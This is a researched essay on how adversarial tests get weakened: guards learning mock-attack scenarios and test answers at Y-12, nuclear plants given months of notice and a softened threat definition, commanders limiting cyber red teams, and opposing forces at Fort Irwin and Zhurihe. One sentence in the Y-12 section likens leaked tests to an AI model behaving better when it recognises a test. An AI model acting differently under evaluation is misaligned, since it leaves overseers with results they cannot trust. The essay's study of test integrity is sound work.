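The government tests the guards at American nuclear sites with mock armed attacks, called force-on-force tests. The guards are Blue because their defence is on trial, and the usual complaint is that the tests are too easy for them. In the cases below, somebody helped the guards before the attack rather than changing the result after Red had won. The guards were told about the attack, allowed to prepare specially for it, or protected by a rule excluding some of the weapons that attackers might use. The score would then be misleading even if the referee recorded it honestly.

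Two agencies are responsible for the tests. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the nuclear weapons plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial power plants. Private companies supply many of the guards at both.

### How a mock attack works

The agency first defines the attack that the guards must be able to stop. This "design basis threat" covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and the details are secret. The site is not responsible for stopping worse attacks.

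*NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes how the commission prepared a mock attack in the mid-2000s. Inspectors visited the plant in advance, worked through attacks on a tabletop and chose the targets, which were sets of equipment whose loss could release radiation. The attackers then wrote a plan for reaching the targets, and the inspectors approved it. During the exercise, a second set of armed guards protected the plant against any real attack.

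Both sides carry weapons that fire a laser, and sensors on each person register fatal hits. Controllers follow the players to keep them safe, enforce the rules and settle disputes about who is dead. A test typically consists of three attacks over three days, and the attackers win if they reach and "destroy" a complete set of targets.

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes a test, watched by GAO auditors, in which attackers got inside the protected area in all three attacks and reached their targets in two. It was unclear whether the guards had shot them first, partly because the laser equipment had malfunctioned and the controllers were poorly trained. The NRC's inspectors stayed until the plant had installed more equipment, and they ordered a second test. Over the next six months the plant spent $37 million on security improvements, such as raising guard posts off the ground and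 demolishing buildings that could hide attackers, and then passed the second test.

### Y-12 and the four easy victories

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Live tests of its defenses cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them to check the results. On 26 June 2003 the guards defeated all four mock attacks, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, and the site's federal manager became suspicious.

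The manager asked the department's Inspector General to investigate the guards' unexpected victory. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) reports that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The victory alone did not prove cheating, since the simulation might have underrated the guards, and a live test is a good way to find that out.

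Richardson (2004), in *Statement of Herbert Richardson*, his testimony to Congress as deputy inspector general, said that certain events in the simulations identified each attack, so a guard who had seen the simulations could tell at the start which target the attackers were heading for. The two guards denied that seeing them had affected what they did or what they told others. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

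The test was supposed to provide data for the site's security plan. Four victories by the guards would have suggested that the simulations were too pessimistic, and the planners might then have left two real weaknesses unfixed. Guards who know the target in advance can do well in a test even if they are not good at guarding. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

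The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers at the guard companies had been passing on secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose and whether they would stage a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead.

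In other stories, guards followed the mock attackers as they toured the site to plan their assault, and parked trucks where they would provide cover. Managers replaced weaker guards with stronger ones and kept six or seven extra people armed and ready. Some guards took the batteries out of their laser gear or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline so that hits wouldn't register.

The inspectors found this testimony "credible and compelling" but had no documents to support it. Wackenhut Services had been the guard contractor since 2000, and two employees named by witnesses denied passing on secrets. They said the company concentrated its training on the most vulnerable places, which the tests also attacked, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. This could explain extra practice at one building, but not how guards knew the number of attackers. One of the two accepted that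 guards had tampered with laser gear years before, and a Wackenhut official had admitted the use of stand-by guards. The advance viewing in 2003 is well established, some of the older practices are probable, and the claim of nearly 20 years of leaks depends on witnesses' memories.

Wackenhut supplied the guards being tested and also helped to plan the tests in detail. It had a financial stake in the results, because the department considered its performance when setting its award fee. The DOE Office of Inspector General recommended stronger barriers between planners and guards, and asked officials to consider the findings when they set the fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites, agreed.

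Wackenhut had already begun recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions, to prevent the use of stand-by guards. New laser gear also kept data that could reveal some kinds of tampering, but nobody had used the data to reconstruct the two tests that the inspectors reviewed.

### The protesters and the answer key

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside and beat on the wall with a hammer. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not notice the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

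The alarms had gone off, but a fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. The site had nevertheless been receiving high marks for security in quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and senior officials considered it one of the best in the country. The break-in showed that the high marks were unreliable, but not that leaked tests had made the guards careless, since broken equipment and poor communication explain much of the failure.

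A month later, the department sent inspectors to examine the whole security organisation. At about 11 pm on 29 August, one of them was riding in a guard official's patrol vehicle when he found a copy of the written knowledge test the guards were due to take the next day, with the answers included.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test spread. The inspectors had emailed it to "trusted agents", people at the site who agree to keep test material secret, so they could check its accuracy. An official at the company running Y-12 forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, by then called WSI, who was not a trusted agent. It then reached captains, lieutenants and ordinary officers. The sender of one email warned that "it would not be a good idea" to leave the questions lying around or for an officer to be holding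 them during an audit.

WSI's staff all denied any intention to cheat. Supervisors said they thought the document was a training aid and had not noticed its heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", according to Oak Ridge Today. The inspector general did not believe they had missed the heading but had no direct evidence that they meant to cheat. The department's inspectors rewrote the test before anyone took it, and WSI later lost its contract at the site.

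The inspectors had shown the test to the contractor because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard work to check the questions. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received a copy, but said that commenting on it was not his role. NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused a position of trust. The DOE Office of Inspector General thought the deeper cause was the government's lack of expertise, which was why the contractor had been given the answers. Both explanations seem right, but punishing the official would not have given the government anyone else to check the next test.

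### A year's notice at the power plants

The NRC began a regular programme of mock attacks on commercial power plants in 1991. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants, and at 27 of them, or 47 per cent, the attackers had simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long criticised the NRC's security rules, but David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who ran the programme, gave a similar figure. According to testimony by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, Orrik told Congress in 2002 that attackers had managed to simulate sabotaging a set of targets in 46 per cent of tests.

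The plants lost this often despite having plenty of time to prepare. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reports that the NRC gave them up to 12 months' notice. A plant needed some notice to find a second team of guards to protect it during the exercise, but many plants also used the time to hire more guards for the exercise, put up fences and build new firing positions.

GAO's auditors went through the reports on all 80 tests held up to September 2001:

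| Defences on the day | Tests | Plant lost at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, or guards given extra training | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The plants chose whether to prepare, so preparation may not account for the whole difference. The second row also probably includes plants that had prepared. An NRC official told the auditors that 52 of the first 55 tests used more guards than the security plan required, on average 80 per cent more, although the written reports mention extra guards in only 11. If he was right, at most 28 of the 80 tests used the normal number, so at least seven of the 35 supposedly ordinary plants had extra guards.

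GAO's totals come to 29 failures in 80 tests, or 36 per cent, well below Orrik's figure, probably because the two counted failures differently. Both rates are high given that the plants knew the attacks were coming.

After the test, a plant could send the extra guards home, and the NRC could not object because it could only enforce the written security plan. DOE also gave its sites up to a year's notice and let them strengthen their defences. But it required them to write any improvements into their security plans, and its inspectors returned to check, so the preparation made the sites permanently safer. The NRC banned extra guards and barriers in November 2000 but held only eight more tests before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

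The attackers were also weak. Plants used off-duty guards and managers, who had no training in terrorist tactics and carried rubber guns. Some had an interest in losing, because a successful defence made their own plant look good. The NRC replied to GAO that the problems were relatively minor and that the auditors had overlooked changes made since September 2001.

### The industry's plan to test itself

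The NRC had already tried to end the programme in the summer of 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* reported that some plant owners had complained about its cost, though others said it had improved their security. Orrik filed a formal dissent, other staff supported him, and the dispute reached the press. On 4 November the NRC defended the decision, noting that it had not relaxed its security requirements and that ordinary inspections would continue (NRC 1998). Those inspections could show whether a plant was following its security plan, but a mock attack was a much better test of whether the plan would work. Six days later the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered the staff to restart the programme, beginning with the 11 plants they had not yet tested (NRC 1998).

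The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. In a second dissent, Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman contrasts the proposal with the existing programme, in which he says the NRC provided the attackers, but GAO and the NRC's inspector general both found that the industry provided them. The industry therefore already supplied both attackers and defenders, although the NRC chose the scenarios.

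Lyman believes the NRC would have accepted the plan if the attacks of September 2001 had not made weaker security politically impossible. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to test each plant at least once every three years.

### One company for guards and attackers

When the NRC redesigned its tests after 2001, it wanted better-trained attackers. The industry preferred each plant to keep its own attackers, because it feared that a single permanent team would exceed the level of training set in the design basis threat. In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should create a pool of attackers to NRC standards. The following June, NEI gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. A Wackenhut subsidiary had supplied the guards at Y-12, the site of the leaked simulations that the inspector general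 had reported on five months earlier.

POGO called Wackenhut's role in supplying both attackers and guards a "blatant conflict of interest". The fear was that its attackers would go easy on its own guards. An NRC manager also wondered whether they would be more aggressive at plants guarded by competitors. The NRC defended the choice, arguing that a company familiar with nuclear plants would make a more capable enemy. One commissioner thought the old system had been worse, because guards had played the attackers at the plants where they worked. He had a point, since the new attackers were at least strangers to the guards they faced.

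Wackenhut and NEI promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to the chief executive, that recruits would come from rival companies too, and that nobody would attack their home plant. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but noted that they were voluntary and that the NRC could not enforce them. NEI's head of security admitted that he had to take the chief executive's word for the reporting line. In March 2006 the attackers' manager moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

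The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of a leak. The NRC's own inspectors knew how long a guard should take to move from one post to another after an alarm, so they could investigate a possible leak if someone arrived too soon.

In June 2003 DOE had offered to supply the NRC with both attackers and controllers, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of their paper to the commissioners. The inspector general found that the offer could have met the deadline and that the staff should have included it. DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, which guarded no power plants. This would have reduced the conflict of interest, but the NRC would have relied on the company at the centre of the Y-12 case. The NRC later listed G4S, a security company that also guarded power plants, as the attackers' manager, but by then the NRC described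 the separation between attackers and guards as a requirement.

### Shrinking the assumed attack

A plant can also do better in a test if the assumed enemy is weaker. In January 2003 the NRC's threat analysts sent a draft of a new design basis threat to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. NEI objected to several parts, and GAO compared its objections with the outcome.

NEI argued that the vehicle bomb in the draft was improbably large, that the police would probably detect it, and that some plants lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away. The analysts reduced the bomb to the size NEI had suggested, saying that terrorists had rarely used larger ones. NEI also objected to certain weapons, saying that one would make the plants' bulletproof shielding obsolete and that another would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against. The analysts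 removed several of these weapons but kept one that terrorists had used around the world since the 1970s, which the commissioners then removed.

NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed the draft after studying the intelligence further, not because the industry had objected. GAO did not disprove this. It called the process "generally logical and well defined" but said it gave the appearance that the industry had influenced the threat assessment. The final version was weaker than the analysts' first draft but tougher than the version it replaced, with more attackers, more weapons and a larger bomb.

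The commissioners had a reasonable argument for setting some limit, since a private company cannot be expected to fight an army. NRC rules do not require plants to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States". This exemption dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. But the commissioners never explained how they decided what was reasonable for private guards, or whether cost was a factor. DOE had similar intelligence about the size of terrorist groups, but when it defined the threat to comparable sites, it included several weapons that the NRC left out.

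The process mixed up what terrorists might bring with what plant owners should pay to stop. Terrorists can still use a weapon that is too expensive for a private company to defend against, and the government needs to know that the plant is exposed. Testing some plants against the analysts' original list would have shown how exposed they were, regardless of who then paid for the defences. The NRC did approve tests that went beyond the design basis threat, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly winning their first two mock attacks.

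GAO recommended that the NRC give its commissioners written criteria and separate the threat analysts from the people who collect the industry's comments. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, and its officials said detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. GAO recorded in a follow-up that the NRC later assigned other staff to handle the comments.

### The return of self-testing

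The NRC still runs the tests, and Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants fail each year. But in April 2026 the commissioners adopted an arrangement much like the one the industry had wanted before 2001. After the current three-year cycle, each plant will conduct a single exercise itself, and the NRC will observe it. NRC staff must explain by June 2028 how the change will work.

Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that the commissioners had approved their staff's recommendations. Lyman writes that the staff never offered the option the commissioners approved, and an NRC staff paper supports him. The paper proposed two exercises per inspection and an optional larger role for plants in writing the scenarios. Lyman also doubts that the change is compatible with the 2005 law.

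NRC (2026) argues that the new process will make better use of the plants' resources, and says the agency will still review and approve the scenarios. That review should make it harder for a plant to choose an easy attack. But a single exercise is less likely to expose a weak plant. If a plant has a one in three chance of losing each attack, it will lose at least one of three attacks about 70 per cent of the time, but a single attack only 33 per cent of the time.

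Approving the scenario also does little to keep it secret. Even when the NRC ran the tests, GAO worried about how many people knew the plan. Its auditors saw a plant employee make gestures during a safety check that may have shown the guards where the attackers would go that evening. A plant that runs its own exercise will have to trust the plan to employees who work with the guards being tested.

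## Cyber attack teams in American military exercises

The teams that attack computer networks in large American military exercises have usually had to stop soon after breaking in, whereas the attackers at the nuclear sites could carry each mock attack through to the end. The command that runs the exercise decides how far the teams may go, and the network being tested is usually its own.

### What the teams do and who pays for them

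A combatant command is a headquarters that controls American forces in one region, such as the Pacific, or for one task, such as transport. In a major exercise, its staff direct a campaign against an imaginary enemy, and a cyber red team plays that enemy's hackers. The team tries to enter the command's networks, stay there unnoticed and steal useful information. If the rules permit, it also corrupts data or shuts systems down, so the staff must run the campaign without them. The staff and the network's defenders are called Blue.

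The networks that cyber attack teams target in exercises are often ones the command uses for its real work, so a team must have permission before it accesses one. The armed services own most of the teams. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), pays for much of their work in exercises and sends assessors to watch.

DOT&E mainly judges whether new weapons work. It took on exercises after Congress ordered the commands and services to hold realistic evaluations of their network security, and gave it $7.6 million to begin. DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises* describes the order in the office's report for 2003. (The years of these reports are fiscal years, which end in September.)

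This arrangement avoids one weakness of the nuclear tests, in which the industry supplied both attackers and defenders. DOT&E gains nothing if a command looks secure, but the command can still veto an attack.

### The commanders' reasons

If a cyber assessment takes down the network on the first morning and stops the exercise, the commander may have to send thousands of people home without the practice they came for. A five-day exercise is "barely long enough" to confirm that forces are ready for their basic missions, according to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for 2017. The chapter for 2020 put the cost of a large exercise at $8 million to $18 million, and that of its cyber assessment at $400,000 to $800,000.

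DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2015 reports that commanders gave the office much the same explanation, saying they had many other training objectives and feared that cyber attacks could distract from these or make them impossible. The organisers of Millennium Challenge had faced a similar conflict between training and testing.

Safety is a stronger reason for limiting attacks. Unlike a simulated missile, an attack on a working network may affect people who are using it for real work. DOT&E wanted more attacks, but its *Cybersecurity* for 2014 calls the limits on such networks "understandable". Two years later, DOT&E agreed that commanders were right to refuse crippling attacks that might endanger personnel.

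These reasons justify refusing a particular attack at a given time, but they don't explain why disruptive attacks had to be rare. A commander could allow them on the last day, when most of the training is over. In 2016 DOT&E proposed that the Joint Staff sponsor one exercise a year in which surviving a cyber attack was a primary training objective, which would mean the attack no longer had to compete with the rest of the training. In 2017 it asked for set periods of realistic attack within major exercises.

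### The same complaint for years

In 2014 the commands allowed the teams to do more than before, including some disruption in several exercises. But DOT&E reported that the commands mostly limited the teams to getting in and taking information, and usually stopped the opposing force from using what the teams had taken. For example, a team might steal the plan for a landing, but the opposing force could not use it to position troops at the beach.

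DOT&E's wording hardly changed after that. In 2015 it wrote that exercise authorities "seldom permitted" attacks on the scale expected of an advanced enemy, and in 2016 that they "seldom allow" them. By 2019 it had, by its own account, been reporting the lack of realism for "more than a decade". In 2020 it wrote that planners were "generally reluctant" to let attacks degrade their networks. It returned to "seldom permit" in *Cyber Assessment Program*, its chapter for 2021.

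In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered all the commands to assess their critical missions under realistic cyber attack within three years. Exercise authorities came to expect red teams after that, but DOT&E reported that the teams' activities were "severely limited" because the commands did not treat cyber as a training objective. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta repeated the order in 2012, shortly before budget cuts shrank or cancelled exercises. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2018 found that the demonstrations Mullen had asked for "have yet to become routine".

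All this comes from DOT&E, which was one side of the argument and wanted more attacks and more money for the teams. It wrote "seldom" without giving a number. In 2015 it listed the 13 exercises and sites it had assessed, but not how many of the commands had refused an attack. It also reported that in one 2014 exercise, the defenders of Transportation Command's network stopped a red team from disrupting the command's missions. The commanders, at least as DOT&E relays their explanation, defended the limits and did not deny that they existed.

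The number of assessments grew much faster than the teams' freedom to act. DOT&E counted 54 events in 2018, 45 in 2021 and, in its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, 49 in 2022. These totals include smaller events, such as checks on physical security, so they are not directly comparable with the 13 in 2015. DOT&E classified 29 of the 2018 events as "Mission Effects with Cyber Operations", which suggests that the teams were affecting missions in some form by then. But a year later it still found that most exercises ruled out major effects.

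DOT&E objected to commands ruling out some attacks beforehand, whereas the control group at Millennium Challenge undid damage that Red had already caused. A ban, like other changes made before play begins, is harder for outsiders to spot.

Restricting the attack teams also leaves less to learn from an exercise. Since the teams could rarely finish an attack, DOT&E had to estimate the damage from how far they had got into the network. In 2015 it judged that in many cases the information they reached could have enabled "catastrophic" physical effects. That may have been right, but neither DOT&E nor a sceptical commander had a failed mission to examine. The defenders also missed the chance to practise recovering from attacks. In 2019 the assessors saw very few commands do so, partly because the teams had seldom been free to do anything that required a recovery.

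The teams were also weaker than the enemies they portrayed. DOT&E thought in 2019 that most could imitate a moderate threat at best, and that none could routinely match the most advanced states. Experienced members kept leaving for private companies. A command that held off such a team under these limits learned little about how it would fare against a major power.

### Practice networks and standing permission

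Teams can avoid the safety problem by using a cyber range, a closed network built to resemble a real one, where they can attack at full strength without harming anything. DOT&E thought ranges might be the only acceptable place for a full attack of the kind an advanced state could mount. The Pentagon put about $750 million into them in its 2017 budget, more than two thirds of it for a training system. Ranges are good for teaching, and most of the network defenders who trained on one with DOT&E in 2015 called it the best training they had received. But ranges are a poor way to find the mistakes in a particular command's own network, such as a forgotten update.

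Standing permission lets the teams look for those mistakes. They previously needed new ground rules for each event, and the paperwork delayed tests. The teams then had a week or two to imitate an enemy who might have spent months preparing. In 2014 Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved rules that let teams operate all year. By 2019 DOT&E was paying for this work at six commands.

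The longer operations found serious weaknesses that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, according to DOT&E's 2016 chapter. They also needed more people than the Pentagon had. In 2021 DOT&E described the operations as more "part-time" than persistent.

Attack teams got more time inside networks but were still not allowed to break anything. In 2021, when six commands were taking part, DOT&E complained about the limits on disruption in almost the same words as in 2015.

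DOT&E therefore tried to use its money to persuade commands to permit realistic effects. In 2015 it planned to focus the next year's assessments on commands willing to do so, and in 2020 it promised to prioritize funding for assessments that allowed such effects. This rewards commanders who take the risk, but it also means that the least willing commands get the least testing, though their networks may need it most.

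DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for 2023 credits several commands, led by Indo-Pacific Command, with moving from training exercises to more realistic "mission rehearsals". Leaders of the cyber opposing force also helped control groups work out how a successful intrusion would have affected the mission, and the controllers wrote those effects into the scenario.

This method leaves the working network unharmed while making Blue cope with a loss, but it depends on the control group's judgment. DOT&E still wanted a wider range of disruption, so it designed a separate wargame to take leaders through failures that exercises generally did not permit.

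### Findings that nobody fixed

Even a team with complete freedom achieves little if the command ignores its report. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) examined the red teams' reporting in 2013 and again in its *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020). The auditors found the department's approach to fixing the weaknesses haphazard, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020).

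The Joint Staff agreed to revise its instructions to require commands and agencies to address the teams' findings and report what they had done. DoD OIG also recommended that the head of Southern Command rank every unfixed weakness by risk, act on the serious ones immediately and have an approved plan for any that had to wait. DoD OIG's online record of the audit lists four recommendations as still open.

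The department had 330 open cybersecurity recommendations at the end of September 2019, according to DoD OIG's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*, and DoD OIG counted 459 in August 2020. Some dated back to 2011. These totals cover much more than red-team findings, and they can rise because auditors issue more recommendations, so they are only indirect evidence that commands ignored the teams.

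Commands could fix weaknesses quickly when their leaders cared and assessors came back to check. In 2018 DOT&E described a major command whose leaders reported its weaknesses to the Pentagon and made repairs a top priority. The command fixed them all within 60 days, and the assessors confirmed the repairs. DOT&E called this cycle "find-fix-verify", and by 2023 it was reporting that commands "almost always" did better at the next assessment. DOT&E was judging its own programme, but repeating an attack is a fair way to test a repair.

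The cycle works best for a specific vulnerability in a network, because a team can retest it. Testing whether a staff can keep fighting without its network requires disruption that commanders were reluctant to allow.

### The staff cut of 2025

In a memo on 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian staff. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* quotes the memo as calling for a "targeted, deliberate and expeditious" reduction. Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

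The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, according to figures totalled from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 posts, more than the office had according to GAO's table. The unit responsible for the exercise assessments fell from ten posts to five but was back to nine by January, a better recovery than most of the office made.

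DOT&E also supervised fewer weapons programmes. GAO counted 265 on its list in 2024 and 173 in 2025, while POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports a drop from 251 to 152. GAO found that several factors shortened the list, so the staff cut may not explain all of the decline. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

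GAO found that by June 2026 the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Quade gave a more favourable account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence" while removing duplicated work and supporting Hegseth's plan to deliver weapons faster. Both accounts could be true, since testers can remain honest and still have too little time to do their work properly. GAO is the more reliable source on whether they have enough time, because it was not reporting on its own work.

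GAO was studying the oversight of weapons programmes, so its findings do not show whether commands have restricted red teams more since the cut. According to DOT&E, the cyber assessment programme was still working with Cyber Command in 2025. The teams belong mostly to the services and could continue without DOT&E, but DOT&E was the office that told Congress, year after year, what the commands would not allow. POGO discovered that DOT&E had removed the links to 25 years of those reports, and has put copies online.

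## Exercises in which the opposing force is allowed to win, and the rules that protect it

American commands could limit the cyber teams' attacks because the teams were attacking the commands' own networks. Units that train at the US Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, have much less control over their opponents. The centre keeps a permanent opposing force that usually beats them, and the army sends units there to learn from losing.

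### Losing in the Californian desert

The army created the training centre at Fort Irwin in 1979, and units began arriving two years later. *All Together at Fort Irwin*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes its routine in 1989, when 14 groups of 3,500 to 5,000 soldiers came to train each year. They spent three days collecting borrowed tanks and supplies and met the opposing force on the fourth. That force, which then imitated a Soviet formation, rarely lost a battle, and one colonel told the magazine that the kindest description of it was "an uncooperative sparring partner".

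As in the mock attacks on nuclear sites, weapons fire lasers and sensors register the hits. The centre also tracks movement, collecting satellite positioning data throughout each 14-day visit, according to Werner, Leone and colleagues. The centre's staff, called observer-controllers, follow the visiting units and note what the instruments miss, such as an order that arrived late.

After a battle, the observer-controllers lead an after-action review with the unit's leaders. They discuss what the leaders planned, what happened, why the two differed and what the unit should do next time. A commander may remember sending his reserve forward in time, but the recorded positions and radio traffic can show that it left an hour late. The unit also takes home a package of findings to guide its later training.

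The visiting commander controls neither the enemy nor the observers, so he can't have a lost battle reversed to save his reputation. But the opposing force is there to train the visitors, as Dean Cash pointed out when defending Millennium Challenge, so it is less free than its record suggests.

### Whether the training works

For *Impact of the Army's National Training Center* (1984), GAO surveyed units before and after they visited the centre. It expected the army to benefit in the long term as more soldiers repeated the training, provided the army corrected certain problems. In *Army Training* (1986), GAO found that the army had made the training realistic but had not realised the centre's potential. The centre was also meant to measure objectively how well organisations and weapons performed, and GAO had examined whether the army was using the exercise data to find the causes of poor performance.

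Army researchers reported in *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance* that units did better at the centre when their leaders had been in post longer, and worse when they had emphasised individual training at home. These were preliminary correlations from the first units studied. They suggest how units might prepare for the centre, but "combat performance" meant simulated combat at Fort Irwin, so they don't show how well training there prepares units for war.

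Air combat provides better evidence that a skilled mock enemy improves results in war. According to figures that the Pentagon's scientific advisers published in 2001, US Navy fighters over Vietnam shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost up to 1968. The navy then opened the school known as Topgun, where instructors flew as the enemy, and the ratio for the rest of the war was about 12.5. The air force had no such school at the time, and its ratio stayed near two. The numbers of aircraft were small and the navy made other changes too, so Topgun may not account for all of the improvement, but the air force provides at least a rough comparison, which nobody has for the tank battles at Fort Irwin.

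### Home advantage

The opposing force fights over the same 1,000 square miles month after month, knows them extremely well, and has an advantage in teamwork. Colonel John Rosenberger, who commanded it, explains in CIMSEC's *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1* that his soldiers recognised each other's voices on the radio and knew whom they could rely on. A visiting brigade was a temporary collection of units, often from different bases, that had seldom trained together.

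A visiting unit's defeat is therefore poor evidence of how it would do against a real enemy, who might be on unfamiliar ground and badly organised. But Rosenberger's explanation fits the army's finding about leaders who stay in post. If teams that stay together do better, the army could keep its brigades together for longer before they fight.

Home advantage is a bigger problem when the army uses the centre to test something new. If a brigade with a new radio loses, the radio may be bad, or the brigade may have lost because visiting units nearly always do. Grossman (1995), in *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, concluded that experiments there can produce useful qualitative insights, but that a single visit is too small a sample for reliable numbers. He also thought the training environment limited what the data could show.

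### China's opposing brigade at Zhurihe

China's army has a permanent opposing force at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. Chinese exercises reverse the American colours, so the visitors are red and the enemy is blue. In 2014 seven of the army's best brigades went there for a series of exercises called Stride. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, counted six confrontations with the opposing brigade, of which the visitors won one, with heavy losses. Brahmand's *"Opposing forces" win six out of seven drills*, which relays Chinese state media, reports seven battles, also with one win for the visitors. Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reports that the winning brigade suffered 50 per cent casualties.

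The organisers helped the opposing brigade to win. According to Popular Science, they told it where the visitors were and gave it airstrikes and an occasional nuclear strike. This is the reverse of Millennium Challenge, where the control group ordered Red's air defences to reveal themselves to Blue. Giving away the visitors' positions decides much of the battle, so the Stride results don't show how a Chinese brigade would do against an enemy who had to find it first.

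The help is easier to justify at Zhurihe because the exercises were meant to expose weaknesses, particularly in how junior leaders responded to setbacks, and nobody appears to have used the results to claim that a new concept worked. The visitors' defeats were also reported in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which is unlikely to have printed them against the leadership's wishes. Senior officers seem to have treated the losses as problems to fix. The *South China Morning Post* reported that a later three-day exercise at Zhurihe for nearly 200 senior commanders included a session on correcting faults that the opposing force had exposed more than a month earlier.

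T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence office, lists the Zhurihe base among China's key training sites and describes Stride as one of the Chinese army's two capstone exercise series.

### Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia

In May 2025, Ukrainian drone operators with recent experience of war played part of the enemy against NATO troops in Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 people from 12 countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians had "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and carried out some 30 strikes on other targets in half a day. Aivar Hanniotti, an Estonian who led an opposing unit of about 100, told the paper that the enemy side had eliminated two battalions in a day.

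The ten Ukrainians accounted for the 17 vehicles and 30 strikes, while Hanniotti was describing what the whole opposing force achieved. Retellings often combine these figures into a story of ten Ukrainians who wiped out two battalions, or even beat an army of 16,000, but that number covers everyone in the exercise, and the attacking force in this scenario numbered several thousand. A mechanised battalion has dozens of vehicles, so "eliminated" presumably meant that the battalions could no longer fight effectively, which is a matter of judgment. The figures also came from people on the winning side, as did most of the early claims about Millennium Challenge.

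Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal, who runs the Estonian military's unmanned systems programme, told the newspaper that the exercise was designed to create stress and mental overload quickly. That is a sound aim for training. The result is good evidence that the troops hid badly from drones, since participants described them leaving tents and vehicles in the open. It is weaker evidence of the losses they would have suffered in a war, when fear would have given them a stronger reason to hide.

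### Support from above the person being tested

The exercises at Fort Irwin and Zhurihe depend on armies that have chosen to fund permanent opposing forces and let them win. Most opposing forces and red teams are temporary and work for someone who would prefer good news. Official bodies have repeatedly advised on how to protect them but have seldom measured whether the advice works.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) is the fullest American attempt. The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". It counted opposing forces and devil's advocates as red teams, along with teams that attack a system. It also concluded that Millennium Challenge had been "more demonstration than experiment", although one of the task force's government advisers came from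 the command that had run the exercise.

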